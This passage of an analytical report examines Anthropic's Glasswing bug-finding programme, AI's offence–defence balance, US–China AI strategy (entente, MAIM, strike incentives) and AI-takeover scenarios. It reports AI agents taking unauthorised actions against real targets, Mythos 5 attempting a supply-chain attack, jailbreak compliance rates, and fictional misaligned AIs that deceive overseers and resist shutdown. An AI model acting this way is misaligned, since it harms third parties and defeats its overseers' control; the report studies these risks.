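*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a harsher count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who found only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that Anthropic found almost 12,000 more possible flaws between September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes. He calls the result a staggering failure.

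Both 217 and 629 are Anthropic's own numbers. Cornelißen traced the smaller one to entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public register of flaws, while the larger one counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded the larger total as 421 in early September. By that count, maintainers released about 208 patches in the two months, not 15, which is much better but still few compared with more than 5,000 reports.

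In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally have before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, and the people who repair software were already overloaded. The first explanation no longer applies, because the 90 days for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that group, about 60% of the flaws in it would still have been open in November.

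### Whether the danger was real

Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the surge in publicly recorded security flaws. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 for 2026 and could credit 442 of them to Anthropic. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

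A steady share is only partly reassuring, because if the number of records doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. In an August interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity had said that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. Either exploitation rose later in the year or the two statements are based on different counts.

Garrity also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would also result in few attacks, since maintainers heard about these flaws first. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six. The difference between two and six is too small to show either that Glasswing worked or that it was unnecessary.

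Schneier had been sceptical from the start. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the launch "very much a PR play" and noted that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper, public models. If those models could find the same flaws, part of Anthropic's lead never existed. Anthropic accepted in May that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but said they cannot find the most sophisticated ones or exploit them as effectively. Schneier still took the danger seriously. He agreed that Mythos Preview was better at turning flaws into attacks without human help, and expected security to change drastically before people were ready for it.

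### Why finding outruns fixing

A company can search for flaws faster by running more copies of a model. Each flaw then has to pass through several stages that depend on people:

1. A security researcher reproduces the flaw, to check that it is real, and judges how serious it is.
2. Anthropic or a security firm checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report.
3. The software's maintainers decide whether they agree, then design and test a patch.
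4. They release the patch, and users install it.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's disclosure policy is to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. A serious flaw takes an average of two weeks to patch.

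Anthropic can shorten its queue by sending reports unchecked, but this moves the work of checking them to the maintainers. By November it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports unchecked, some because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones.

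Anthropic says that 94.2% of the 6,376 flaws its security firms checked were real. Garrity finds that hard to believe, given how many findings Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates. But the figure excludes findings the firms didn't check, and Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Anthropic says the number of patches is a better measure of the programme's effect.

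Misjudging a flaw's severity also wastes time. When Garrity compared ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that high. Maintainers who trust Claude's rating may work on a minor flaw before a dangerous one.

Delay also creates extra work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. He warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaws, and that person could be an attacker.

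AI can write patches, but the two models tested in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* had a low success rate. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex, high-impact flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of help. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the software did. Many patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

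Those six flaws were harder than most, and developers have released stronger models since. Companies have also had more success patching their own code. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. They could decide for themselves what to change, whereas an open-source patch usually has to wait for a volunteer.

### When a head start is long enough

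A head start protects a system from a flaw only if defenders repair the flaw before attackers catch up. If the repair takes *R* weeks and the lead is *L* weeks, the system is safe from that flaw when *R* is less than *L*. Otherwise, attackers may have *R* − *L* weeks to exploit it.

The table compares two imaginary flaws, one in a browser and one in a shared library. Both take two weeks to patch, in line with Anthropic's average. The browser updates itself, while users of the library take 13 weeks to install the patch. Infosecurity magazine reported in October that the ratings company Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take about that long to patch. The lengths of the other stages are assumptions.

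| | Browser | Shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for somebody to check it | 1 week | 12 weeks |
| Writing a patch | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Installing it | 1 week | 13 weeks |
| Total repair time | 4 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Exposure with a 3-week lead | 1 week | 24 weeks |
| Exposure with a 22-week lead | none | 5 weeks |

Three weeks is roughly the lead Anthropic had over OpenAI, and 22 weeks is about the time from the launch of Glasswing to the release of GPT-6 Astra. These calculations assume that attackers strike as soon as they catch up, so real exposure would usually be shorter. A faster AI search would not help the library, because the library's 27 weeks start only once somebody has found the flaw.

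Mozilla had fixed Firefox's 271 flaws by 22 May at the latest, 45 days after the launch and more than three months before GPT-6 Astra's release, which puts Firefox on the safe side of the line. Much of the open-source software is on the other side, with 4,458 reported flaws still lacking a known patch almost seven months after the launch. Even if half of those reports were false alarms, more than 2,200 flaws would remain, not counting those Anthropic had found but not yet reported.

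The number of flaws matters as well as the time each one takes to patch. Maintainers patched 532 between 22 May and 2 November, or about 3.2 a day. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. A five-month lead would cover about 490 patches, so the benefit depends heavily on whether maintainers patch the most dangerous flaws first.

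Defenders can seldom lengthen their lead, so they have more to gain from shortening repairs. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits pay for more AI work, but they don't give volunteers more time. Cornelißen's own much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. This method takes longer per flaw, and nobody has shown that it would work for thousands.

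### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The *offence–defence balance* describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. In April, Schneier thought defenders had the advantage for the moment, because finding a flaw to be fixed is easier for AI than both finding it and turning it into an attack. He expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models became public. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that turning flaws into attacks has since become much easier for AI.

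Glasswing also suggests that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who is defending. A company with its own security staff and automatic updates can use a strong model to get ahead of attackers, while the same model may only give a volunteer a longer list of problems. Good defences still help against strong models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed.

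Software repairs have a major advantage over a guardian AI, which would have to keep working for as long as the danger lasted. Once users have installed a correct patch, no later AI can exploit that flaw. But later AIs may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and programmers keep writing new code. Some Glasswing partners now have the model check their software before release. If every developer did this with a model as good as the attackers', the number of flaws in the software people use could fall. Someone would then have to keep giving defenders early access to each new generation of models.

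The model itself must also be safe to give to defenders. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that a routine cyber test led to AI agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It also reports that the Institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that others rely on. Choosing trustworthy organisations does not remove this danger. Anthropic's arrangement since August may reduce it, because many customers now receive Mythos 5's findings but cannot direct the model.

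### Biology and weapons

A project like Glasswing would probably work much less well for biology than for cybersecurity. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, considered it uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, even in cybersecurity. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

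Software owners can fix a flaw once it is found, but discovering that a dangerous virus is possible doesn't remove the threat and could help an attacker. Defenders can prepare vaccines, but they have to guess which threats to prepare for, and they can't deliver a vaccine to a billion people overnight, as they could a browser update. If researchers needed 100 days to develop and test a vaccine, and health services needed another 200 to give it to most people, defenders would need a lead of about ten months, twice what Glasswing seems to have had over most attackers. They could reduce the lead they need by stockpiling masks and improving ventilation, which work against many diseases, but those also take time to make and install.

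Defences against physical weapons have similar delays. An AI might take a week to design a better system for stopping drones, but factories would still have to build it and soldiers would have to learn to use it. If that took two years, a rival that could build new attack drones quickly could have the advantage for 19 months, despite the defender's five-month lead in design.

When repair is so slow, developers have more reason to keep the dangerous ability out of their models. In October, the Institute tested one way to do this by removing hazardous data before training open-weight protein models. The method worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but someone might be able to undo the protection with further training.

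## A lead for the democracies, and how rival states would respond

Project Glasswing gave software defenders a head start of a few months. Amodei wants democracies to have a much longer one over authoritarian states, above all China. This applies the build-first strategy to countries instead of companies. A government that falls behind can respond by building a better model, but it can also use sabotage or missiles.

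### The entente

Amodei described the plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and called it an entente, a word for a loose alliance. It has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips and to the machines that make them.
2. It uses its lead in AI to gain military superiority.
3. It shares the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that support its strategy to promote democracy.
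4. Once much of the world has joined, the remaining rivals decide they would do better to stop competing and accept the same terms.

In a passage that *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes, Amodei calls the military superiority the stick and the shared benefits the carrot.

The United States had already begun to take the first step. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly in the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

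Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) updates the plan with two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and by 2028 has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains more from AI than the United States does in some areas, because it adopts AI faster and sells it more cheaply abroad.

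Chips are the main reason Anthropic thinks a long lead is possible. It cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting computing power in other countries, and using *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

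A lead of 12 to 24 months would be large at the present pace of AI progress. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, a model 12 months ahead of its rival could handle tasks about six times as long, and one 24 months ahead could handle tasks 34 times as long.

The lead would also give democracies time to be cautious. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. With an 18-month lead, American companies could spend an extra year on alignment, as Amodei would like, and still be six months ahead, but with a four-month lead they would fall behind.

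This argument also depends on Chinese developers being less careful if they were ahead. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that the Chinese models were easier to misuse. They are much weaker evidence about who would keep control of a superintelligence, which no company knows how to do.

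### What would make a rival accept

Amodei expects rivals to accept the coalition's terms because they would otherwise face a stronger opponent, lose potential allies and miss out on new medicines and economic growth. Suppose China's leaders value catching up at 100 and staying behind at 10, and think they have a 25% chance of catching up. Competing is then worth 32.5 to them. Suppose also that the coalition's offer is worth 60 to them if the coalition honors it and nothing if it doesn't. They should accept only if they think the coalition is more than 54% likely to keep its word.

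China's leaders have reasons to doubt the offer. They would give up power, while many of the benefits would go to ordinary Chinese people. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei also advocates using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* interprets his 2024 essay the same way, as a plan for the coalition to use the benefits of AI to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then use the technology to defeat their censorship. A government that expected the coalition to undermine its censorship would be foolish to agree to stop competing.

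Beijing would have to concede less under the 2028 scenarios. Anthropic wants the United States to use its lead as leverage in talks about AI governance, military competition and trade, and it thinks talks on safety would go best from a position of strength. China's leaders could make that kind of deal without agreeing to their own replacement. But the United States would also have to offer something, and Beijing would probably most like it to relax chip controls, which Anthropic wants to tighten. Amodei likewise wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

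Sharing AI widely could also shorten the lead. Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers to many questions, so each new country with access gives a rival another place from which to collect those answers. The coalition could more safely share what its models produce than the models themselves. A new malaria drug, for example, would benefit a poor country without helping anyone train an AI.

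### Why a rival might strike first

The physicist Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. Katzke and Futerman explain how it could be a mistake even for someone who cares only about American security. They accept the main reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what a rival would do if it believed this too.

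Nuclear powers are safe from conquest because an attacker would risk losing its own cities. A rival's AI that could disable a country's nuclear forces would remove that protection. The country would therefore have to act before the AI existed, for example by attacking data centres or chip factories.

Whether it would attack depends on how it weighs the risks. Let *d* be the probability that the leader's AI will bring domination, at a cost of *L* to the rival. A strike prevents this with probability *s*, but starts a major war with probability *w*, at a cost of *W*. Striking reduces the rival's expected losses if

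s × d × L > w × W.

Suppose domination and war are equally bad for the rival and a strike has a 50% chance of working. If the rival thinks domination is 30% likely, it should strike only if the risk of war is below 15%. If it thinks domination is 80% likely, that threshold rises to 40%. The stick in Amodei's plan therefore makes an attack more tempting, because it makes domination seem more likely. The carrot, a share of the benefits, would make an attack less tempting if the rival believed the offer. If sharing the benefits made life under American dominance only 40% as bad as war, the threshold would fall from 40% to 16%.

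Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such an attack, and they find problems with each:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The United States might hide how close it was. But a project this large needs data centres, power and supply chains that other countries can observe.
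- The rival might expect to win. But it would expect this only in a very close race, in which the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

If China can steal American research or models, it can keep up and the lead disappears, but if it cannot, it has more reason to use force.

A little evidence supports this. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in a game risk nothing by attacking, and real leaders have avoided direct wars between major nuclear powers since 1945.

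### Whether both sides would rather hold back

A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI. This would be hardest if capability jumped suddenly enough to give a decisive advantage, the prospect that motivates the race, because there would be little time to develop new safety methods. The country would then have to remain a democracy even though a few people controlled a system stronger than its army.

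These three barriers are why Katzke and Futerman call the contest a trust dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, racing alone was worth 12 and mutual restraint 10. Suppose instead that a country racing alone gets 12 if it clears all three barriers and nothing otherwise. With an 80% chance of clearing each one, racing alone is worth 6.1 on average, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again only if the country is more than 94% confident of clearing each barrier.

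The required confidence is high, so the claim is fairly robust for a country that cares about all three dangers. But the people who decide may not care about them all. For example, a president or party leader who expected to control the AI might not count the concentration of power as a loss. That would leave only two barriers and lower the required confidence to 91%, and ambitious leaders often overrate their chances.

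Whether the two countries can hold back then depends mainly on inspection. Katzke and Futerman draw on arms control research, which finds that inspection works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. Otherwise, inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet be using its product.

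This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Companies need chips both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, so a satellite photograph of a large data centre doesn't show which it is doing. Katzke and Futerman themselves warned that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Inspectors would probably have to look inside the data centres, and countries would have to give up some secrecy.

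### If winning brings no decisive advantage

Capabilities spread, which is one reason to share Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that a winner could dominate the losers. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A small gap on a test can hide a larger one on harder work, but the narrowing shows how quickly a rival can follow.

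Another reason is that a country needs more than a good model to win a war. Bauschard points out that before AI can fly a fleet of drones, somebody has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the battlefield. China might be ahead in some of these while the United States had the better model.

If these doubts are right, a rival has less reason to strike, but also less reason to accept the coalition's terms, because it can defend itself and catch up later. The entente would then give democracies some useful advantages but no power to decide who else builds advanced AI. The best case for the entente may rest on an intermediate lead, long enough to allow time for safety work but too small to threaten China's survival. But Beijing would have trouble telling that lead from a more dangerous one, and Anthropic's description of an "overwhelming AI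 advantage" would do little to reassure it. As Bauschard says, such a lead could make China think its time to act was running out.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no country would make a bid for dominance through AI, because each would know that the others would sabotage its project.

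Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival would have a reason to interfere whether or not it expected the project to stay under control. If the project's owners kept control of a superintelligence, they could dominate everyone else, and if they lost control, everyone would be in danger. The rival could begin with spying and then have insiders or hackers quietly damage training. If this failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

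The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers deter each other by being able to retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a country has to act on a forecast of what a rival's research will lead to, rather than respond to an attack that has happened. It therefore needs to see the research, know when to act, and keep its action from starting a war.

Other countries can count data centres and measure their power use, but they would find it much harder to detect a better training method or a thousand AI agents running experiments on existing chips. Supporters of MAIM answer that intelligence services already spy on AI companies and that countries could add inspections. But companies are trying to become harder to spy on. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the weights from theft, and some of the same measures would hide its progress from a worried government.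 The entente's need to keep secrets from China therefore conflicts with MAIM, which requires China to know enough to stay calm.

**Knowing when to act.** *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI research that runs without humans as especially dangerous because it could set off an intelligence explosion. But AI is taking over this research gradually, and there will be no clear signal when it has taken over enough to set one off. A government that waits for certainty could act too late. If full automation made research ten times faster, then in the two months a government took to decide, research would advance as far as it would have in 20 months at the old speed.

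The threshold for an attack may not need to be exact, because a company or government that does not know what would provoke one may stay well back from anything that could. But a vague threshold also allows mistakes. If a government had a 5% chance each year of mistaking ordinary training for a bid for dominance, it would have about a 40% chance of making that mistake at least once in ten years.

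Sabotage has not always led to war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site before its discovery in 2010. Iran did not go to war over it, but it did replace the centrifuges. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. Sabotage can therefore delay a project, but it may also push a state to continue the work in secret.

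An attack on an American AI company would be a greater provocation than either of these. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to make clear in advance which responses they would consider, and to put large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures should help, but they don't guarantee that an American president would treat the destruction of a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars as a limited act.

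A long lead makes this problem worse. The country with the better AI would also have better cyber defences, so hacking would probably be the first option its rival lost. Bombs and missiles would work for longer. MAIM is therefore safest when countries are close in AI capability, and the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants could leave China with only the most dangerous ways to interfere.

MAIM is a plausible reason for a government not to announce a rush to build superintelligence, but a much weaker basis for a lasting peace, because every improvement in secrecy, algorithms or cyber defence could upset it. A treaty with inspections would meet many of the same needs without either side having to attack anything to find out whether the other was serious.

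### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a lead of the kind Amodei wants, and offered to share the benefits. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards. The authority would also inspect every country and promote peaceful uses. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only after the system was working.

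Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had the bomb. It would also have lost its veto in an organisation where America's friends had a majority. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

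A fairer offer might have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. But the dispute over who should give up power first would arise again under the entente, because the coalition would ask rivals to stop competing while it kept its military superiority.

The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first bomb just over four years after the first American test. Many American officials had expected the monopoly to last longer. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

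During those four years, the United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, and the Soviet Union did not attack the United States to prevent it from building more bombs. The lack of a Soviet attack is only weak evidence against Katzke and Futerman's view of superintelligence, because the early monopoly was not decisive and the Soviet Union had no good way to strike American factories. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten western Europe.

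Amodei compares his plan to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The offer of technology eventually worked better on countries that were not rivals of the United States. The programme helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to disarm. Sharing the technology also helped India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using American heavy water.

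The comparison is useful mainly for the politics, since the technologies differ in several ways.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead | Just over four years | Probably several months |
| Who held it | One government | A few competing companies |
| What a rival still needs after stealing the secrets | Uranium or plutonium | Chips and power |
| Use in the civilian economy | Almost none | Widespread |
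| Whether it can act by itself | No | Yes, sometimes against its operators' wishes |

Most of these differences make the entente harder to carry out. Its leaders have less time, they cannot easily separate AI's military uses from its economic ones, and rivals can copy much of what an AI can do by asking it questions. The last row could make agreement easier, because an AI that escaped control could threaten the country that built it, whereas a bomb in a guarded bunker threatened only the other side. This gives even the leading country a selfish reason to accept limits.

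### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American models are still ahead, but by less than Anthropic hopes. In May, Anthropic estimated the gap at several months or more, though it called such estimates uncertain. That is consistent with the lag of four to seven months that the AI Security Institute found for Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. The true gap may be smaller because, according to Anthropic, Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private.

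The American government is trying to widen the democracies' lead. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the use of advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and requires a licence where the amount of computing power is significant. This was one of the loopholes Anthropic had complained about. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to these data centres.

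China can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sees few Chinese orders for the chip because China is trying to build its own, though he thinks China is many years behind. If he is right about China's plans, US export controls may lengthen the American lead now but encourage China to stop relying on American suppliers, which would eventually remove American leverage.

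The two governments have also begun to cooperate. At a Washington summit in September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). (The channel's official name refers to "super intelligence", which is what American documents now call all AI.) They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

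If rogue agents from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick and believable explanation through the channel could stop China from retaliating. But the channel does not limit what either country builds, and officials could use it to lie.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI. This agreement would reduce the risk of an AI starting a war by itself, though neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the agreement and the competition were unrelated.

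Trump and Xi disagreed about going further. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to address its security risks and keep it under human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes warm personal relations between the two leaders but no settlement of the dispute over chips.

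The clearest sign of Chinese concern about losing control of AI came that month from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

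If China's leaders believe the essay, they have a reason of their own to hold back, as a trust dilemma requires. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, a state that fears disaster more is more willing to pause. But China also clearly benefits from persuading the country that is ahead to slow down, and an essay commits Beijing to nothing. A better test of its leaders' belief would be whether they let foreign inspectors into China's data centres.

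These events mainly suggest a race, with some agreement on how to handle accidents. The chip rule is meant to widen the American lead, and neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. There is little public evidence that states are using sabotage to deter each other. Covert sabotage might succeed without leaving such evidence, but it is unlikely to deter a rival unless a state makes the threat clear.

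The hotline could still lead to limits on AI. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, and that August they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could agree on the test ban quickly because each could detect the other's tests from a distance, without sending inspectors. They didn't agree on the first limits on their long-range missiles until 1972. The nearest equivalent to the test ban for AI may be a limit on the largest training runs, if the United States and China can find a way to verify it without revealing how the models work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

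## Scenarios in which friendly and hostile AIs exist at the same time

If neither governments nor companies can agree on limits, friendly and hostile AIs may coexist, with none strong enough to remove the others. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave a reason to think humans could compete with hostile AIs in such a world.

### Copying whatever a hostile AI does

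Christiano assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that they can decide later what to do with it.

Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans with friendly AIs control the other 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 equal groups, each group is as strong as the hostile AI. If every group can also do whatever the AI does, none of the 100 parties has an advantage, so each can expect to end up with 1% of the resources, which leaves humans as a whole with 99%.

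The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

If the assumption held, humanity would need neither a singleton nor a pivotal act. Friendly AIs would only have to hold most of the resources when the hostile one appeared. Dai prefers to treat the assumption as something researchers could try to make true. If that proved too hard, he thinks it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to prevent hostile AIs, or to get governments to coordinate.

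The assumption has to hold almost exactly, because small advantages compound. If a hostile AI started with 1% of all resources and its resources grew 10% a year relative to everyone else's, it would have as much as everyone else combined after about 48 years. At 50% a year, it would take about 11 years.

### Strategies that humans cannot copy

Copying hostile AIs' strategies fails if friendly AIs are much less capable. It can also fail when they are equally capable, because some strategies work only for a side that doesn't mind the damage. People need food and breathable air, while an AI needs chips and power. If both sides could release a lethal virus, only the hostile AI could credibly threaten to. Lies and bribes raise a similar problem, since a friendly AI that used them freely would be less friendly.

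People may also waste their share. Christiano worries that some will hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Others may not care much about the distant future. If humans used nine-tenths of their 99% for present needs and the hostile AI saved everything, it would have 9% of the resources left for shaping the future instead of 1%. Christiano thinks this kind of advantage arises only once and doesn't change the basic dynamics. Dai replies that humanity could still lose much of what the universe has to offer, even if it happens only once.

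Dai's deeper objection is that a controllable AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that understands their goals and plans around the mistakes, and that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the user would tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, rather than give narrow orders such as starting a car company. The broader instruction makes the AI competitive, but its users would have to accept many steps they could not understand.

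Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't guarantee peace. Humans would also have an expected share of 99% if they had a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of extinction. To replace that gamble with a certain 99% share, the two sides would have to make a bargain and keep it.

### Three scenarios, three bargains

The AI Futures Project, the group that modelled the effect of Anthropic's delay, has written several detailed scenarios that include such bargains. The scenarios are useful as arguments, because a treaty in a story needs specific terms, and readers can ask whether anyone would keep them. They are not evidence about what will happen, since the group chose every event.

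*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese one, DeepCent. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is far better than people at AI research and secretly misaligned. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead assumes that OpenBrain has strong American rivals and that Agent-4 fights back when humans try to shut it down.

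| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | OpenBrain, by about two months | OpenBrain, after losing its lead and regaining it | The United States, narrowly, after falling behind |
| Who bargains | Two misaligned AIs | A friendly American AI and a misaligned Chinese one | A friendly American AI and two hostile ones |
| Terms | Both countries disarm and adopt a joint AI | The Chinese AI gets resources in deep space and accepts peace on American terms | The hostile AIs get 75% of space; humans get 25% and keep Earth |
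| Enforcement | Chips that run only the joint AI | The same | Mass shutdown of chips, then the same |
| Result for humans | Nearly all die | They survive, and China's government falls | They survive, and several governments fall |

**The race ending.** OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite evidence that it is misaligned, because DeepCent is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Both countries build robot armies with their AIs' help until war seems likely. The AIs then suggest a treaty to replace themselves with a new AI, Consensus-1, that will serve both countries. Over several months, the two countries swap their old chips for tamper-evident ones that can run only Consensus-1.

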